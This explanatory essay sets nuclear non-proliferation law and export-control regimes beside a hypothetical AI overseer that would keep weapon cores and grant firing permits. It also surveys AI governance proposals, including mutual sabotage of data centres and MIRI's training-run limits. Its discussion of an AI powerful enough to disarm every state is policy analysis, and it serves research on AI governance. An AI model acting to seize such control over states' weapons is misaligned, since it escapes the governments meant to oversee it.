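The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, if North Korea is still counted. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons. Every other party promises never to acquire any. In return, those states get access to civil nuclear technology under IAEA inspection, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

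Many countries feel cheated by the disarmament part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. NTI's *Understanding the text of the treaty* describes the preamble's wording on disarmament as vague and without a clear timeline. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and that Russia and the United States held about 90% of them.

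Article I matters most to the applicant. Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the five nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever", "directly, or indirectly". If the United States left a complete but locked device on her ranch, it would therefore break the treaty by transferring a weapon, even though it kept control. The legality of NATO's nuclear sharing is disputed even though American troops guard the bombs, and Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) describes it as an intractable problem.

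Withholding the core probably helps the owner's case under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty doesn't define a nuclear weapon, but a casing with nothing in it that can explode is hard to describe as one. On the day of a test, the overseer would bring the core and fire the device, so the owner would never have a complete weapon.

The AI overseer might raise more legal problems than the private owner. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which covers international bodies as well as countries and people, as American officials told their NATO allies in 1967. If the United States handed its cores to an AI that answered to several governments, it would break Article I, however well the AI guarded them. An arrangement that required American consent for every action might be legal, since the United States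 would keep control, but one that let any five of nine governments open the vault almost certainly would not be. Changing the treaty requires the approval of a majority of all its members, including all five nuclear powers and every country on the IAEA's 35-seat board.

### Rules for private persons

Treaties bind states, so for a long time what a private person could legally do depended on the country they lived in. Making sarin was not a crime in Japan until April 1995, the month after Aum Shinrikyo released it in the Tokyo subway. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its 193 members to make its prohibitions part of their own criminal law. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar but more loosely worded requirement. Even so, according to Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, the spread of such weapons to non-state groups was not on the international agenda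 before September 2001, although the Tokyo attack had shown that it should have been.

The Security Council closed the gap on 28 April 2004. Under UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), every state must do three things:

1. Give no support to non-state actors that try to make, get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. Pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to do so.
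3. Keep dangerous materials secure at home, and control them at the border and in trade.

A Chatham House briefing explains that the Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it give orders, having declared the spread of these weapons a threat to peace. The resolution therefore binds countries that never negotiated or signed anything. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the United States circulated a draft among the five permanent members for months before the ten elected members saw it. Diplomats complained, with some justification, that the Council was writing laws for the whole world. The resolution also set up a committee to follow what states do to carry it out, at first for two years, and the committee still exists.

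UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If a government licensed someone to keep a nuclear bomb, that person would arguably be acting under its authority, and the resolution wouldn't apply to them. But the 186 or so countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can't lawfully let anyone have one, and Article I prohibits the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from giving one away. Only the nuclear-armed countries outside the treaty could try it: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which says it has withdrawn.

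National laws in the United States and Britain prohibit private possession of atomic weapons, with no exception for good intentions. In the United States, knowingly possessing one carries a sentence of 25 years to life. In Britain, possessing or detonating one carries a maximum sentence of life.

Laws this broad can be applied to people they weren't meant for. In the 2000s Carol Anne Bond, of Pennsylvania, smeared irritant chemicals on her best friend's car, mailbox and doorknob because the friend had had a child with Bond's husband. The friend got a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014 because it didn't believe Congress had meant a treaty on chemical warfare to cover a personal dispute. Her appeals took years,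 even though the law was public and her lawyers could argue about what it meant.

### How an export licence works

A bomb programme needs special materials and machines, and few countries make all of them. Governments therefore control who may buy them from abroad. A typical case goes like this:

1. The exporter looks up the product on his government's control list, which describes sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge by their performance.
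2. If it is on the list, he applies for a licence and names the buyer and the purpose. The buyer usually signs a statement promising not to resell the goods or use them for weapons.
3. Officials check the buyer against intelligence reports and against sales that other governments have refused.
4. They approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.
5. After delivery, they may visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be.

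Export control lists cannot cover everything, so most systems add a "catch-all" clause. An exporter normally needs no licence for an ordinary pump, but does need one if they know, or their government has told them, that the pump is for a weapons programme. The clause gives exporters a legal duty to act on their suspicions, but it works badly when they avoid asking how their goods will be used.

If only one country refused to sell, the buyer would go to its competitor. Four groups of supplier countries therefore agree on common lists.

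| Group | Began | Members in 2025 | What its lists cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 countries | Nuclear material, reactors and equipment, and ordinary goods useful for them |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the European Union | Chemicals, microbes, toxins and laboratory equipment |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 countries | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction, and their parts |
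| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 countries | Conventional arms and other "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. None of the four export control groups is a treaty. Members make decisions by consensus and carry them out under their own laws, so one member can block a change to a group's control list, and nobody can punish a member that ignores the list. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

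Officials check some end users more closely than others. In recent years the US Department of Commerce has handled roughly 40,000 licence applications a year and made somewhat more than 1,000 checks on foreign buyers, about one for every 30 or 40 applications. Officials choose the riskier buyers to check, so this ratio makes the checking look weaker than it is. Licensing also can't stop a sale that the government itself wants. In the late 1980s British ministers let the firm Matrix Churchill sell machine tools to Iraq although they had reason to know that Iraqi arms factories would use them. Customs officers prosecuted the firm's directors, but the trial collapsed in 1992 because a former minister admitted this in court.

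Export licensing does not restrict an applicant who gets her device domestically. If she tried to build one, it would delay her by years, long before any lock on a finished weapon became relevant.

### The record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counted in 2017 that 31 countries had explored getting nuclear weapons, 17 had started a programme, and ten had ended up with usable weapons. The tenth, South Africa, took apart its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil, and Libya gave up its programme in December 2003. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil, after years of rivalry, created a joint agency in 1991 that sends inspectors from each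 country to check the other's nuclear plants.

It is uncertain how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. South Africa gave up its weapons as apartheid was ending, Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes after civilian governments had replaced the generals, and several other countries stopped because they had an American security guarantee. But the treaty gave them a recognised way to prove that they had stopped. The general view, fairly summarised in the notes to the draft AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, is that there are probably fewer nuclear states than there would have been without the treaty, but that India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. The IAEA's board has found six members in breach of their safeguards duties: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. They make up about 3% of the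 countries that promised not to build a bomb, and only North Korea has one.

One of the worst failures of export control was the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that had access to secret centrifuge designs, took what he had learned back to Pakistan, and led its enrichment programme. For more than fifteen years from the late 1980s, he and a network of businessmen in several countries sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received documents describing a weapon. A factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts for the network said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports at the time and passed one only in 2010.

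The seizure of the ship bound for Libya exposed the network in October 2003. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and the president pardoned him the next day. He never stood trial in Pakistan. Resolution 1540 followed less than three months later and required every country to control its exports, to address gaps like Malaysia's. The important point for the comparison with an overseer is that Khan was a national hero who ran his own laboratory, protected by the state whose consent the system depended on, and not an applicant whom someone had failed to screen.

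North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In the early 1990s inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that it was resuming the withdrawal and needed to wait only one more day. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

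North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Measured by the intervention margin, that was a very long warning, yet the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on the nuclear programme only five days after the test. The margin formula assumes that whoever gets the warning is able and willing to act on it, and here the governments concerned could not agree. China and South Korea feared a collapse on their border, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. An AI overseer would not have been distracted, but it would have needed to use force against a state with thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul, and its attention would not have made that safe.

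### The treaties in late 2026

Enforcement has become harder since then. Russia and China voted for tighter Security Council sanctions on North Korea up to 2017, but vetoed another round in May 2022. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that reported on violations. Russia had also blocked the renewal, in late 2017, of the investigators who had blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. When UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

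New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, ended on 5 February 2026. According to Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends...* (2026), this left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023. The two sides also lost a routine exchange of information, which had included more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons in fifteen years, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *For the first time in decades...* (2026).

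In May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document at their review conference. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never have nuclear weapons, while Iran wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Geo News adds that successive drafts dropped their expressions of concern about North Korea and their call for a successor to New START. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that a single regional dispute also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail, and that these meetings shouldn't focus on such disputes. The treaty remains in force without a final document. A vote to leave would do more damage, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible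 shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that in November Iran's parliament was debating whether to leave.

On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, though Xi Jinping left out China's usual condition that the other two must cut their arsenals deeply before it will talk. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that there is no timetable and that Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

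An AI overseer that guarded every core would have a single point of failure. The treaties were supposed to avoid this, since nearly two hundred governments each have their own police, customs officers and courts. Malaysia's lapse in 2003, for example, did not expose the nuclear material stored in France. But the Security Council, New START and the review conferences all depend on cooperation among the great powers, as do most of the supplier groups, because they work by consensus. Disputes among those powers have weakened all of these at once, a common-cause failure that is slower than a software fault. Export and criminal laws kept working throughout, and no private person has acquired a nuclear weapon.

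### The two approaches side by side

| | Treaties, laws and export controls | An AI overseer that grants permits |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States, and through their laws the people in them | Each person directly, and states only if it is strong enough |
| What is limited | Making, possessing, trading and testing | Firing, and holding a complete weapon |
| When the limit acts | Often years before a weapon exists | From the permit until the moment of firing |
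| What happens on a violation | Protests, sanctions, prison, sometimes war | The attempt fails |
| Who consented | Governments that signed, and all UN members for Resolution 1540 | Perhaps the governments that set it up, but hardly the neighbours |
| How it fails | One country at a time, usually with warning, or through a quarrel among the great powers | All at once, possibly without warning |

The overseer's clearest advantage is in the table's row on violations, because a treaty can't physically stop anyone. The Khan network did business for years because each government could act only in its own territory and only if it wanted to. The overseer would also treat a president and a rancher alike, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty was never meant to do. That gives people who object to a world divided into nuclear haves and have-nots a reason to prefer the overseer.

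Existing treaties and export controls leave more time to intervene, at least for nuclear weapons. Refusing an export licence adds years to that time, though it inconveniences some legitimate factories. An AI overseer that lets people have nearly everything except the fissile core would step in much later. It could control exports too, but it would then be doing what governments already do while also granting permits.

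A flat ban also makes violations easy to recognise. If the police stop a van today and find a nuclear device in private hands, they have found a crime. If the overseer had permitted 10,000 devices, and each went by road to a workshop or test site once a year, the police would come across thousands of lawful devices for every stolen one. An overseer with a good register could tell an officer within a minute whether a device was lawful, but the register would have to be right every time, and a ban doesn't require one.

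Consent is the hardest criterion to judge. The applicant never agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither did most people alive. They can vote out a government that signed it, though, and a government can withdraw on three months' notice. This right to withdraw is a serious weakness, because North Korea used it to leave. But many governments were willing to join because they could leave, and few would accept an overseer that offered no exit.

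### Ways of combining them

The most modest proposal is to give existing bodies AI tools for reading trade records and camera footage, while people keep the authority to act. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) call for a standing forum in which AI developers and weapons experts decide together which new abilities need limits. They reason that the companies will notice a dangerous ability first, but that weapons experts are needed to judge how dangerous it is. More than 100 experts met at Asilomar, California, in April 2026 to begin this work and produced seven principles, which companies, governments and international bodies would still have to put into practice.

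The applicant's request would still fail under the same laws, and at most the software might help the police find out sooner if she went ahead anyway. A mistake in the software would do little harm, since the people in charge could ignore it or switch it off. But the Security Council would be as stuck as before, because better evidence doesn't help when its members disagree about what to do with it.

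*Superintelligence Strategy* applies the old methods to AI itself. Its non-proliferation strand has three parts, each modelled on an existing weapons control. Governments would track high-end AI chips as they track plutonium and uranium, and stop smugglers from getting them to terrorists or hostile small states. They would guard the weights of the strongest models as they guard secret designs. AI companies would screen requests as DNA suppliers screen orders. These measures aim to keep people from using AI to make weapons, so the applicant would gain nothing from them except a lower risk that her neighbours are making weapons.

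In the same strategy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state that tries to dominate the world with AI to face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Among the weapons that could upset the nuclear balance, they list a missile defence good enough to take away an enemy's ability to strike back. An overseer that could stop any weapon from firing would do that to every nuclear power at once. If one country built it alone, the others would have strong reason to attack before it was finished, and they couldn't be expected to wait and see whether it was benevolent. On this view, the only overseer that could be built safely is one that the main powers build together, or one too weak to threaten their arsenals, such as one that only kept the cores of private devices.

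*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares several arrangements for AI with their precedents. Among multilateral arrangements for powerful military technologies, they find that only a ban on spread combined with norms about use has a strong historical record. They call a version for AI "NPT+". They find no clear case in which the major powers gave up developing such a technology without having a substitute for it. The nuclear powers that signed the ban on biological weapons, for example, already had a more frightening weapon. They also doubt that non-proliferation would work as well for AI, because ordinary people use AI every day and can carry software anywhere, while only specialists handle the ingredients of a bomb.

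An NPT+ for AI would let a few states have the strongest systems and ask the rest to do without. One of those few states would run any overseer. The applicant would then depend on a machine owned by a government that had kept its own nuclear weapons and had little reason to put them under the machine's control. Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss an "International Monopoly", in which a single organisation holds the most advanced technology. This would need less intrusive monitoring of everyone else, but might reduce national sovereignty.

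The Baruch Plan is the closest match to an overseer that holds the cores. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from the mines onwards. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. It suspected that the authority would have a pro-American majority, and the Americans suspected that a ban without inspection would be worthless. The plan had failed by the end of the year. Only one country had nuclear bombs then, and only a handful, so the obstacles are greater now. The plan also would not have given private people access to weapons.

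Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would restrict AI before anyone could build a full overseer. Their draft agreement would ban the largest training runs and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council, since a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The researchers expect the halt to last decades if necessary, and they admit that the political will doesn't exist. They also accept that it would deprive the world of useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

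The related draft on the If Anyone Builds It website proposes a 15-member council that would include the five permanent members of the Security Council but give no member a veto. Each member would have one vote, and a majority could order a challenge inspection. The agency's head could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. That rule would also be sensible for tightening limits on weapons, though hardly for loosening them. The draft also treats a request for a training run as approved if the agency doesn't answer within thirty days. Copying that rule for weapons applicants would be dangerous, and an unanswered request for a nuclear permit would have to be treated as refused.

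Under either draft, the applicant would get no device and would have no superintelligent overseer to ask for one. A less capable AI overseer could still exist, since counting cores in a vault and checking who has signed for them doesn't take a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues want to preserve the use of existing AI. Their agreement would therefore rule out an overseer that could disarm the world but still allow one that could look after a few privately owned bombs.
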